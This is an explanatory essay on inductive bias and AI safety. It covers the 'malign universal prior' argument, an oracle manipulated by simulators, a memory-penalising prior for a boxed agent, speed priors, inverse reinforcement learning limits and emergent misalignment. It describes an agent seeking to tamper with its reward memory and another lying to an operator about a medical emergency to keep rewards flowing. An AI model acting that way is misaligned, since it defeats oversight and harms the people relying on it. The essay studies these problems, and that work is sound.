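Both programs need laws and starting conditions, a rule for reading data out of a universe, and a way to pick out this recording from all others. The simulators' program also has to specify the agents' behaviour. If agents try to influence the prior in only one such universe in 1,000, specifying one where they do takes about 10 bits. If they have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing which place the program reads, specifying that they guess correctly takes about 20 more.

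The simulators' program needs fewer bits to single out the recording than the direct program does. The direct program has to distinguish this camera from every other place in the universe that could supply data, including the insides of stars, whereas the simulators reproduce only data that would give them influence. Xu guesses that they would consider only one universe in a million to a billion, because they would concentrate on users whose universal machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description. He also guesses that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them. At the upper end of his range, they could consider only one recording in 10^12, which saves about 40 bits.

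The following figures use that saving, but the rest are invented:

| What the program has to specify | Direct program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| How to read data out of the universe | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| That the agents try, and guess the right place | none | 30 bits |
| Which recording to reproduce | 300 bits | 260 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 790 bits |

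The simulators' program is 10 bits shorter, so the prior odds in its favour are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Both programs fit everything the camera has recorded, so the odds stay the same as long as the agents keep reproducing the real data.

Suppose the next digit affects an important decision. The direct program predicts a zero, while the agents arrange for a one. If no other program has noticeable weight, the learner assigns a one a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. If a zero then appears, the simulators' program loses all its weight, but only after the user has acted on the forecast.

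A small change in the estimates could reverse this result. If the agents' chance of guessing the right place were one in a billion instead of one in a million, their program would need 10 more bits and the odds would be even. At one in a trillion, the odds would favour the direct program by 1,024 to 1. Nobody can measure these quantities, and estimates from participants in the debate differ by tens of bits.

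Running more simulations does not necessarily increase their total weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a comment by Wei Dai, who imagines a civilisation running a trillion simulations of another planet. Dai argues that each simulation could carry about as much weight as the real planet. This requires each simulation's location to be about as short to describe as the real planet's. If singling out one of the trillion simulations takes 40 extra bits, each has about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have had, so their total weight is about the same as if there were only one.

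The simulators' program can predict correctly and then switch to misleading forecasts without an extra instruction for the switch. It contains only the laws and starting conditions of the simulators' universe and a rule for reading the output, and the agents in that universe decide for themselves when to interfere. This answers the objection that a program which switches must be longer than one that never does.

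The timing of the interference can still reduce the simulators' influence. If different versions of their program interfered at 100 different moments, all weighted equally, the learner would expect interference at the first moment with a probability of about 1%. After 50 uneventful moments, the simulators would have lost half their weight, and their odds would have fallen from 1,024:1 to 512:1. Wyeth argues that moments with short descriptions must become rare as time passes, because there are only so many short descriptions. A learner should therefore eventually discover that it is not in a simulation of this kind, although this could take many years.

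### Whether the agents could control the output

Agents in a simple universe could not easily control what a program reads. A short program might read the first cell of the Game of Life from the first step, long before any agents evolved. Xu relays Christiano's reply that the direct program has a similar difficulty, since it also has to skip billions of years and then find one camera. A late starting time need not add much to a program's length, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The program could also wait for a particular pattern to appear and start reading there.

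Wyeth is less sure about this. He credits the researcher Abram Demski with pointing out that specifying a very late time may add too much complexity, in which case intelligent life would have to evolve fairly quickly.

A deeper difficulty is that the agents receive no information about how the program reads their universe, because nothing inside the universe depends on what the program prints. For any program that prints a one when a certain cell is alive, an equally short program prints a zero instead. Critics conclude that the agents could not deliberately control the output, and that sensible agents would not devote resources to a guess they could never check.

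Christiano answers that the agents could try many places and many codes at once. If they encode the data correctly for one program and wrongly for another, the second program fails to match the user's recording and drops out. The agents therefore need only some of their guesses to be right. He also argues that a place the agents chose because it is easy to describe should be easier for a program to find than a camera that engineers built for another purpose. This makes successful control possible without feedback, but it does not show that the number of bits required is as low as the 20 in the table.

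Critics have also proposed a program without agents that would search many universes for data that people use in important decisions, then reproduce those data faithfully. If this program were shorter than the simulators' program, it would get the same saving without any risk of interference. Christiano replies that it would have to contain a description of the universal prior and of what makes a decision important, whereas agents can work these things out for themselves. Neither side has written the competing programs, so both are relying on intuition about which would be shorter.

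### Whether the agents have enough computing power

The agents also have to know the user's data and which forecast they want the user to make. No program can compute the universal prior, so agents in a computable universe cannot simulate someone who uses it exactly. They could simulate people who use an approximation, but any practical approximation has to limit or penalise running time. It would therefore give almost no weight to the agents' program, which is extremely slow because it has to compute a universe until life evolves and then compute the agents' simulations. The agents could have much influence only on the exact prior, whose users they cannot simulate.

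Self-reference makes this harder. If the user's method runs the simulators' program, a complete simulation of the user contains a copy of the simulators. That copy must run more slowly than the original, because the original also has to calculate everything else in its universe. The simulators would therefore reach the moment of the user's forecast too late to change it.

Defenders reply that influence does not require a complete simulation. Experts who advise a government can guess how it decides whom to trust and tailor their advice accordingly, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the agents might predict the user's question without calculating every step of the user's method. If the user has somehow obtained exact answers from the universal prior, the agents could also follow the consequences of each possible answer. This requires one more bit for each binary digit of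 the answer that they cannot predict, but the direct program needs the same extra bits, since it can't calculate the answer either.

These replies weaken the claim that the agents' task is impossible. They do not show how accurate an approximate prediction of the user would be, or whether it would let the agents reproduce a long recording exactly, which they must do because a single wrong digit would eliminate their program. The convergence problem that Neth raised in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) is another reason not to assume that results about the ideal prior hold for its approximations.

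Agents with enough computing power might prefer to use it for something else. Xu answers that the effort is roughly fixed, so they might accept it if it gave them influence over many universes. Agents with different goals might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that one simple universe could have most of the weight, or that 100 equally influential universes could each interfere with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely conflicted. Wyeth doubts that agents in separate universes could easily coordinate like this, because they would struggle to reason about one another.

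### Whether accurate forecasting protects the user

The universal prior's convergence guarantee suggests that a user will be safe if they supply enough data before asking an important question, because agents who make false forecasts lose their weight in the prediction.

But agents who want to mislead the user can forecast accurately until the important question arrives. In the example above, the direct program starts with a weight of 2^−800, so the learner's total logarithmic loss can exceed the direct program's by up to 800 bits. Giving the false answer a probability of 0.999 adds only about 10 bits. The guarantee therefore allows about 80 such errors and doesn't limit when they happen.

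The guarantee also assumes that a program can generate the data. If people act on the universal prior's forecasts, later data will depend on those forecasts, which no program can compute, so the guarantee may not apply.

One commenter on Wyeth's post preferred to consider a version that anyone could run in principle, which gives equal weight to all programs up to a certain length that finish within a time limit. Its errors have a similar bound relative to any efficient program in the set. Another commenter answered that agents inside one of these programs could still choose when to make a few false forecasts. A time limit would also usually exclude the direct program, because calculating our whole universe takes far too long. The remaining programs would forecast by shortcuts, and the error bound would hold whether or not any of those shortcuts involved an agent with its own goals.

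The last step of the argument requires the user to act on the forecast. If no one relied on the universal prior, agents would gain nothing by influencing it. A user might also adopt a policy of never doing what simulators want, which would remove the simulators' reason to simulate that user. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that a learner must choose its actions using some model of the world. To the learner, misleading hypotheses are just beliefs about what will happen, and the suspicion that they are misleading would be another belief that depends on the prior.

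### Whether weight on a simulation is a mistake

Even if the learner gives most of the weight to the simulators' program, it has not necessarily made a mistake. Wyeth used to think that these odds would be right. He reasoned that if the best available method of prediction gives substantial weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously, and responding to the simulators would not be a failure.

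Wyeth changed his mind after the researcher Sam Eisenstat explained the argument differently at a conference, and now thinks the universal prior leaves out something that its user knows. Any physical system that makes forecasts about our universe is part of that universe, and somebody probably built it for a purpose. The universal prior does not include this assumption. Under it, the data could equally have come from a dust cloud, so a direct program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Simulators who care only about decision makers provide this information without any extra description.

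In the table's example, if the learner assumed that its data would inform an important decision made with its own version of the prior, the direct program would need only 260 bits to single out the recording, the same as the simulators' program. Its total would fall from 800 bits to 760, and the odds would change from 1,024 to 1 against it to about a billion to 1 in its favour.

This is a stronger criticism than calling the simulation strange, because it points to information that the user has and the prior leaves out. It does not prove that the simulators' program would receive the most weight under the uncorrected prior. Wyeth lists many further requirements. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life soon enough, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes and have a great deal of computing power. The user must also be able to reason about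 the simulators. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

A review posted beneath Xu's exposition argues that the problem can arise for any sufficiently capable agent that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations rather than about the world as a whole, and can work out what civilisations in other universes would do. It denies that a peculiar notion of simplicity is to blame. In the review's example, wizards summon a being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but wonders why it is the summoned saviour and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. Simulators would have a reason to simulate the saviour's point of view, because the saviour makes important decisions. The simulation hypothesis therefore explains why the being is the saviour, which the world's laws do not, and the being starts to serve the simulators.

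The reviewer and Wyeth both attribute the simulators' advantage to the learner's need to explain why it receives these observations and not others. They disagree about how far the problem extends. The reviewer expects any powerful agent with hypotheses of this form to face it, whether or not the agent uses the universal prior. Another commenter objected that people do not reason like this, since no abstract argument about other universes would persuade him to stab his family. The reviewer replied that people have done terrible things because they believed a god would reward or punish them. These cases show that such beliefs can affect behaviour, but not that a capable reasoner would reach them from a preference for simplicity.

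### A simpler argument about simulations

David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior is not essential to the argument. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after each possible decision. People ask it whether humanity's president will, ten years from now, approve of having gone to war with neighbouring aliens or of having given in to their demands.

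The oracle reasons that important decisions like this are rare, but that simulating an oracle's point of view takes few resources. Many civilisations might run such simulations to influence real oracles, so it concludes that it is probably in one. It also estimates that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It therefore expects them to show it an approving president if it recommends giving in, and a disapproving one if it recommends war.

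Suppose the oracle gives this kind of simulation a probability of 0.99. In the ordinary world, the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2. In the simulation, those probabilities are 0 and 1. The oracle's overall forecast of approval is then 0.009 for war and 0.992 for giving in, so people who follow the forecast give in.

Matolcsi identifies two causes of this failure. The first is that the oracle's probability of being in a simulation can differ from other people's. A farmer whose planet the treaty hands over to the aliens can object that simulators interested only in the oracle would have no reason to simulate a farmer's life in detail. The oracle can reply that, in its view, the farmer probably doesn't exist beyond the few words it has heard.

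Matolcsi considers the second cause more important. People asked the oracle for a probability, when they should have considered how much each possibility matters. Suppose approval in the ordinary world is worth a million units, because the decision affects large parts of the universe, while approval in a brief simulation is worth one. War then has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000,000, or 9,000, compared with about 2,001 for giving in. War is now the better choice, even though the oracle's probabilities haven't changed.

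This remedy requires the system to already have the right measure of value. If it has to learn what people value from its observations, simulators could supply misleading observations about that too. The remedy also does not correct the forecasts, so anyone who used the oracle only for predictions would still get the same answers.

If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many simulated oracles and infinitely many real ones, so counting them gives no ratio. One response is to use the universal prior, which gives an oracle more weight the shorter the description needed to pick out its universe and its place there. Simulators can then gain an advantage by putting a single simulation in a place with a very short description, whereas in the finite version their advantage comes from running many simulations.

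Matolcsi's argument avoids the dispute about whether the Game of Life can produce agents, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours, but it still depends on what the simulators want. Critics replied that the simulation hypothesis alone is compatible with almost any observation, so it gives the oracle no reason to expect a reward for one action rather than its opposite. Matolcsi answered that simulators with very different goals would share an interest in having people hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and provides it. This answers the claim that the simulators' wishes must cancel out completely, but it does not show that an oracle could predict their wishes about a particular war.

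### Whether trained networks have the same problem

Nobody has access to exact forecasts from the universal prior, and a network of fixed size can do only a limited number of calculations for each forecast, so it cannot run a program that simulates a universe until intelligent life appears. Critics who accept the argument about the ideal prior have therefore regarded it as a curiosity. Matolcsi, too, thinks it probably won't matter in the near future, because oracles could go wrong in more ordinary ways first. A preference for fast programs would count against the simulators' program more directly, though the forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expresses doubt that this would be enough by itself.

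A network could still reason about simulators without simulating them. People do this when they discuss the argument, and language models learn from what people write. The review beneath Xu's post relies on this possibility when it extends the argument to neural networks. But a system that can describe a hypothesis need not give it much weight. To reach the malign conclusion by reasoning, a network would have to estimate how common simulators are and what they want, and then act on those estimates. It would have to do this without the exhaustive sum over programs that gives the ideal prior its weights.

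The AI models that considered whether they were being tested are not good evidence for the argument either. Developers often put models in artificial situations, so a model can learn from ordinary facts about how people build AI systems that it should expect tests, without giving any weight to agents in other universes.

Training might also produce agents inside a network, by favouring an internal process that pursues goals because it helps to solve the training tasks. In the universal prior, the simulators have influence instead because their universe is short to describe and contains enormous computing power. Evidence that training had produced agents in this way would therefore not confirm the argument about simulated universes, and a flaw in that argument would not rule such agents out.

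Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks, which Christiano thinks is also likely to generalise catastrophically. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse. He considers this a problem for AI alignment. A network can have a bad prior in this sense without representing a simulator, as long as it favours a generalisation that fits the training data but gives the wrong answer somewhere else.

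## Designing a prior that excludes a hypothesis

If a learner might rely on the wrong one of two equally predictive hypotheses, its designers could try to remove that hypothesis before the learner sees any data. They can give it a weight of zero, which is a restriction bias, or a very small positive weight, which is a preference bias.

Data can overturn a very small prior weight but not a weight of zero. Suppose a walker gives the hypothesis that a door is locked a weight of one in a billion, then turns the handle five times and the door never opens. Each failure is 99 times more probable if the door is locked. If the attempts are independent, the odds now favour "locked" by more than 9 to 1. A walker who began with a weight of zero would still be certain after a thousand failures that the door was unlocked, and would explain each failure as a one-in-a-hundred accident.

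### The case for never using zero

Philosophers call a prior regular if it gives every possibility a positive probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended a similar condition, which he called "Cromwell's rule" after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

One argument for regularity is that an exclusion is permanent even if the excluded hypothesis is true. Another is that someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability should be willing to stake everything they own against it in return for a penny. Including a useless hypothesis also does little harm. Giving it a weight of 1/1,024 multiplies all the other weights by 1,023/1,024, which raises the learner's total logarithmic loss by at most about 0.0014 bits.

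No prior can give positive probability to every hypothesis. A coin tossed forever could produce uncountably many sequences, and only countably many of them can have positive probability. Putnam also argued that any predictor a program can run will fail on some sequence that another program can generate. Every real learner therefore excludes some hypotheses, and its designers have some choice about which ones.

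The case for deliberately excluding a hypothesis is strongest when the hypothesis agrees with a rival on everything the learner will observe. Excluding it then does not reduce predictive accuracy but can change what an agent does. In the earlier payoff example, an agent with a million choices ahead would test the proximal hypothesis (that reward tracks the signal) at a weight of about one in nine million. At a weight of zero, it would not run the test no matter how many choices it had ahead.

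But the excluded hypothesis may be the true one, as it is for the camera and the magic box. Suppose the engineers give the proximal hypothesis zero weight, and glare then turns a displayed 0.3 into a reward of 0.8. If all the agent's remaining hypotheses imply that the reward always equals the number on the box, they all give this observation a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. If some of them allow exceptions, the agent will shift weight towards one such as "reward equals the number on the box, unless light falls on the lens". With enough such exceptions, the agent's predictions will be much the same as those of the hypothesis the engineers removed.

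### Many programs for one hypothesis

Deleting a hypothesis from a list excludes it only if it appears there once. The universal prior gives weight to infinitely many programs that make the same predictions. If the shortest has 30 bits, adding an instruction that does nothing might give another of 35 bits. A designer who deletes the first program leaves the second, which has 1/32 of the first's weight.

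A deleted hypothesis can also remain in the prior as part of a mixture. Suppose hypothesis A gives a lamp a 0.9 chance of flashing each time, and B gives it a 0.1 chance. The designer deletes A but keeps C, under which the lamp follows either A or B throughout, with equal probability. After ten flashes in a row, C gives another flash a probability of almost exactly 0.9. C's total loss never exceeds A's by more than one bit, so deleting A hardly changes what the learner can learn to predict.

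Banning every hypothesis that makes exactly the same predictions as the unwanted one would still allow hypotheses that differ from it only slightly. "Reward is the number the camera sees, except on 1 January 2190" makes different predictions, but an agent that believed it would be just as dangerous until 2190. Extending the ban to any hypothesis that agrees closely with the unwanted one on the data so far would also exclude the distal hypothesis, that reward tracks the number on the box, because it has agreed with the proximal one all along.

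### What Rice's theorem shows

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits automatic checks on programs. It applies to properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program makes the proximal predictions. For any program H, we can write a new program that runs H first and then makes those predictions. The new program makes the proximal predictions if H stops and predicts nothing if H runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether H stops, so no such checker can exist.

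The theorem rules out a perfect filter over all programs, but it leaves several options open:

- A checker can be right about many programs and give no verdict on the rest. Designers could then keep only the programs that it had proved acceptable, at the price of losing some good ones.
- The theorem does not cover programs with a fixed amount of memory. A deterministic program of this kind has finitely many configurations, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle what it does. With 300 bits of memory there are about 10^90 configurations, so the search may still be impossible in practice.
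- A program's length is a feature of its text, so anyone can measure it. An algorithm can also determine whether a program uses more than 1,000 memory cells in its first million steps, by running it that far.

The theorem also has no bearing on hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything, such as the perfect vat and the ordinary world. Even an error-free check on what programs compute could not separate them. To separate them, a designer would have to work out what the parts of each program stand for.

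Designers might penalise hypotheses for their memory use rather than their meaning, because memory is easier to measure, if they had reason to think that the unwanted ones need more of it.

### A prior that penalises memory

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a prior of this kind for the sealed-room agent described earlier. The agent plans for one episode at a time, and the operator enters its rewards. Leaving the room ends the episode and cancels any rewards still to come, so the agent has nothing to gain from events outside.

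This has to be true of the agent's situation, and the agent also has to believe it. The operator's rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change later. The agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that alters the right memory cell. One world model implies that the reward is what the operator enters, and another implies that it is what the memory cell finally holds. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

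In this design, each world model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random digits from another, and prints observations and rewards on a third. It also has two work tapes for its calculations, a short one with ℓ cells and an unlimited one. It alternates between two phases:

| Part of the machine | During an episode | Between episodes |
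|---|---|---|
| Short work tape | Available | Available |
| Unlimited work tape | Cannot move | Available |
| Output tape | Available | Cannot move or be written on |

Suppose the operator goes home after an episode and posts a letter. A model in which the operator's entries are the reward can compute the letter's effects after the episode, using the unlimited tape. A model in which later tampering affects the reward has to compute those effects before it prints that episode's rewards, when it has only the short tape.

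The 2019 prior multiplies a model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a fuller version:

w(ν) ∝ β^Space(ν) / (S² × N_S), where Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S

Here ν is a world model, S is the number of internal states in its machine, and N_S is the number of machines with that many states. Internal states can also store information, so doubling their number counts as one extra memory cell. Dividing by S² × N_S keeps the total weight finite even though it is spread over infinitely many machines.

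Suppose two models have the same number of states, but one needs 1,000 cells and the other 1,020. The prior odds favour the smaller model by 2^20 to one (about a million to one) if β is 1/2, and by 10^20 to one if β is 1/10. The prior gives no model a weight of zero, so it is a preference bias.

### From the prior to the guarantee

At the start of each episode, the agent picks the world model with the highest posterior weight and plans using only that model. The safety argument is about which model the agent picks.

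Let μ be a perfectly accurate world model. Lemma 4 in the 2021 paper concerns the probability that, from some episode onwards, the agent's chosen model never uses more space than μ. As β approaches zero, this probability approaches 1, whatever policy the agent follows.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that use more space than μ into a single averaged model. As β shrinks, the prior odds for μ against this averaged model grow without limit. If μ generates the data, the probability that the data favour the averaged model by a factor of c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c. So if the prior odds for μ are above 1,000 to 1, the chance that the averaged model has a higher posterior probability than μ infinitely often is less than 1 in 1,000.

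The lemma excludes models that need a lot of memory, but the designers want to exclude models that give the agent a reason to influence the outside world. They call a world model benign if, whatever the agent does, the model's rewards match some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The number the operator enters is such a quantity, but the final contents of the memory cell are not. A model whose rewards match no recognisable quantity also counts as non-benign.

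The Space Requirements Assumption is that, with probability 1, any non-benign model that is accurate enough about the consequences of the agent's actual policy uses more memory than μ. Intuitively, every accurate model has to keep track of the room, and a non-benign one also has to keep track of the outside world during the episode.

The Eventual Benignity theorem then follows. The chosen model's predictions about the agent's own policy eventually become as accurate as required. By the assumption, any non-benign model that accurate needs more space than μ. By Lemma 4, the agent eventually stops choosing models that need more space than μ, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The probability that the chosen model is always benign after some episode therefore also approaches 1.

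### Evidence for the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They took ten tasks from a public leaderboard and, for each one, found the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured the agent's memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables describing the task's state.

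Networks tended to be wider for environments with more state variables. The width was 8 for swinging up a pendulum, which has three state variables, and 1,600 for a two-legged robot crossing rough ground, which has 24.

This is weak support for the assumption. The same robot on easier ground also has 24 state variables, but its network was only 400 units wide, so network width depends on difficulty as well as size. People who enter a leaderboard are trying to score well, not to use the narrowest possible network. Many of their networks also choose actions without modelling the environment. The survey compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus the world around it. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, but they found no existing data of that kind. They present their survey as a sign that experiments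 could test the assumption, not as confirmation of it.

Even a strong correlation would not fully establish the assumption, which covers every sufficiently accurate non-benign model, including ones nobody would think of building. These models only have to be accurate about the agent's own policy, while μ has to be accurate about every possible action. A non-benign model might save memory by using a crude model of actions the agent never takes, and use that memory to model the outside world.

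### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem does not bound how long the agent takes to become benign, and making β smaller may delay it. Suppose μ requires 1,000 cells, while a rough model of the room requires 900 and has the same number of states. At β = 1/10, the rough model starts with 10^100 times the weight of μ. If each episode doubles μ's weight relative to the rough model's, μ takes 333 episodes to catch up, or 665 at β = 1/100. Until then, the agent may plan with a model that is both inaccurate and non-benign.

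Any fixed β also leaves some probability that the agent never settles on benign models. Designers cannot calculate how small β has to be, because that depends on how much memory an accurate model of the real world would need.

The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the agent. An agent with a non-benign model might try to cause such tampering, and the theorem allows it to do so in any finite number of episodes.

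Christiano objected to an earlier version of the design in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post. When an agent tries to corrupt its memory, the benign and non-benign models make different predictions about the result, so the wrong model loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times. Christiano concluded that a theorem about the limit probably needs no special treatment of memory, because trial and error would be enough. Cohen replied that he wanted the unwanted models to lose without the agent having to try anything dangerous. The penalty may well achieve this, but the published theorem still does not guarantee it, because that theorem also describes only what happens eventually.

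The guarantee also depends on the truth being among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by including every world model that a program can compute, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world and a great many alternatives. They describe the design as "not remotely tractable" and hope its features will carry over to agents that people can build. A practical version with fewer hypotheses might not contain an accurate benign model for the penalty to favour.

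"Benign" also has a narrow meaning here. The prior removes the agent's reason to influence the outside world, but not its reason to mislead the operator. A commenter on the forum post imagined an operator who asks the agent whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, the agent would have reason to answer no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards.

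### Penalising time instead

A designer who wants to disfavour elaborate hypotheses could also penalise running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied two priors of this type. One is their own, and the other, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, dates from 2002. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print the sequence x, the two priors are:

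Filan and colleagues: S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Schmidhuber, up to a constant factor: S(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Under both priors, doubling a program's running time halves its weight. Adding one bit to the program's length also halves its weight under the newer prior, but quarters it under Schmidhuber's.

In the invented figures for the malign-prior argument, the simulators' program was 10 bits shorter than the direct program. Under the newer speed prior, the two programs would be equally likely if the simulators' program took 1,024 times as long to run as the direct one. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, it would have to take about a million times as long. That seems plausible for a program that calculates one universe to simulate another.

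But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so even a program that takes 10^120 steps is penalized by only 400 bits under the newer prior. If a fast program that predicts the camera by shortcuts needs thousands of extra bits to describe the surroundings, a slow program that calculates a whole universe could still receive more weight.

A speed prior can also predict well. Suppose some program can produce a sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. Filan and colleagues show that if a learner uses either Schmidhuber's speed prior or their own, its number of errors on that sequence grows only with the logarithm of the length. For partly random sequences, they prove a weaker bound for their own prior and leave open whether Schmidhuber's has one.

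Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, but neither is computable in polynomial time. The proof applies Putnam's argument to fast programs, whose sequences both priors have to learn.

A time penalty would not work in place of the memory penalty in the sealed room. A benign model still has to calculate how the outside world changes, but it can do so after the episode ends. A non-benign model may do much the same calculation earlier, so the two could take about the same total time and use similar total memory. The two-phase machine avoids this problem by penalising only the memory that a model uses before it prints the episode's rewards.

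### Taylor's list of repairs

If a prior penalizes one feature, hypotheses without that feature can still make the same bad forecast. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* examines several possible repairs to the universal prior and describes a new problem with each.

Suppose people give a learner sensor data and ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Taylor's first repair is to build in the fact that somebody is using these data to make a decision, which the universal prior leaves out. The learner then infers which of the world's prediction systems it might be.

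Aliens could respond by building many such systems themselves. They would guess the humans' data and feed those data to their systems, followed by a message designed to manipulate the humans. If aliens own most of the systems that have received these data, the learner should expect the aliens' message next.

If the designers then told the learner to ignore simulations, that rule would not cover what Taylor calls zoos, just as a ban on one program does not cover a slightly different one. Zoos are real planets that aliens with vast resources could build and fill with real people. The aliens could then tamper with what the person in the room writes.

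Another repair, similar to Matolcsi's, gives more weight to learners whose decisions affect more of the universe. It has the same weakness, because the designers need the right measure of value in advance. If their measure overvalued some worthless region of space, the aliens could give the zoos control over it. Taylor is pessimistic about designers getting this measure right before they have a reliable way to make predictions.

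She doubts that a speed prior would be enough because a program could reason briefly and abstractly about how probable zoos are, without calculating one in detail. A commenter questioned this, since the program would apparently still have to simulate the aliens to find out what message they would send. Neither settles how much computation an approximate answer would take.

Taylor reports a more hopeful suggestion from Christiano, that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. These networks don't reuse parameters in different places, so every step of calculation needs its own parameters, and extra calculation means specifying many more of them. Many modern networks do reuse parameters, and Taylor leaves open whether the argument extends to them.

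Another commenter proposed raising the weight of the right hypothesis instead of lowering the weight of the wrong ones. If the learner could refer to its own source code in few bits, "find the place in the world where this code is running" would be a short instruction, and the ordinary hypothesis would become simpler. The learner could then act cautiously wherever the remaining hypotheses disagreed. The designers wouldn't have to describe every kind of simulator or zoo, but they would still need a rule for acting cautiously.

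### When no bias can repair the data

These designs try to make the learner favour the right hypothesis. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a limit on how far this can work when a learner has to infer what someone wants from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods do this by inferring a reward function, which scores possible outcomes or actions.

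Suppose Maya walks through a park to a bakery every morning. She may want the bread or she may enjoy the park, and both reward functions fit her walks. If the bakery moves across town, a learner that always assumes people want bread will send her to the new location, which is right only if she wants bread. A learner that always assumes people enjoy the park will keep sending her through the park, even if she wants bread.

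Skalse and Abate state this generally. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever we want to know, such as where the person should go now. An inductive bias I picks one reward function that fits the data. For the learner to be right about everybody, we need:

g(I(f(R))) = g(R) for every reward function R

Their Theorem 77 shows that this holds only if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same answer to g, in which case every bias works. Otherwise no bias works, because I returns a single reward function for each set of data, so the learner gives a single answer, which cannot match two different right ones. Theorem 79 extends the result to learners with a mistaken model of how people's behaviour depends on their goals.

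A bias can help a little if the learner only has to be nearly right. Suppose Maya's tastes could lie anywhere on a scale from 0 (only bread) to 1 (only the park), and her walks are consistent with every point on it. A learner that guesses 0 could be wrong by as much as 1, while one that guesses 0.5 could be wrong by at most 0.5. Skalse and Abate show that no bias can reduce the worst error below half the largest distance between two reward functions that fit the same data. In most of the cases they studied, that distance was either zero or very large, so halving it would make little practical difference.

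Restricting the set of possible reward functions can do more. If the learner considers only people who want bread, Maya's walks are no longer ambiguous. In a more realistic case, designers might allow only rewards that depend on the situation and the action, not on where the action leads. This can remove an ambiguity that would otherwise make a learned reward unreliable when the results of actions change. The restriction works only if the true reward function is in the allowed set, the same condition that makes any zero weight safe.

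The theorems require the learner to be right for every possible reward function, which is a severe test. If nine out of ten people who take Maya's walk want bread, a bias towards bread will be right nine times out of ten. Skalse and Abate similarly argue that if the true reward function is probably simple, a learner that looks for a simple one will probably end up close to the truth, provided that the data leave little ambiguity among the simple ones. The magic box example would not meet that condition if "the number on the box" and "the number in the camera's image" were about equally simple, because a complexity limit that allowed one would probably allow the other.

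## Changing the inductive bias of a neural network

Designers can change a neural network's architecture, starting parameters, training data or training objective, and any of these changes can affect which of several equally good fits the network ends up with. They can't simply delete a hypothesis, because the network has no list of hypotheses to delete it from.

### Two lessons in the same training data

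Suppose a developer fine-tunes a helpful language model on health questions answered with bad advice. The model could learn to be harmful only about medicine, or to be harmful in general. Both behaviours give the training answers the same probability, so those answers are not evidence for one over the other.

In practice, models often learn the general lesson. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

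Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied the choice between the two lessons in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They found that a model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine if the training objective penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's answers and the new model's:

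D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log₂[p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and new models give to answer y. Suppose the original model gives a safe answer to a cooking question with probability 0.99 and a dangerous one with probability 0.01. The penalty is zero if fine-tuning leaves these probabilities unchanged, and about 0.92 bits if it changes both to 0.5.

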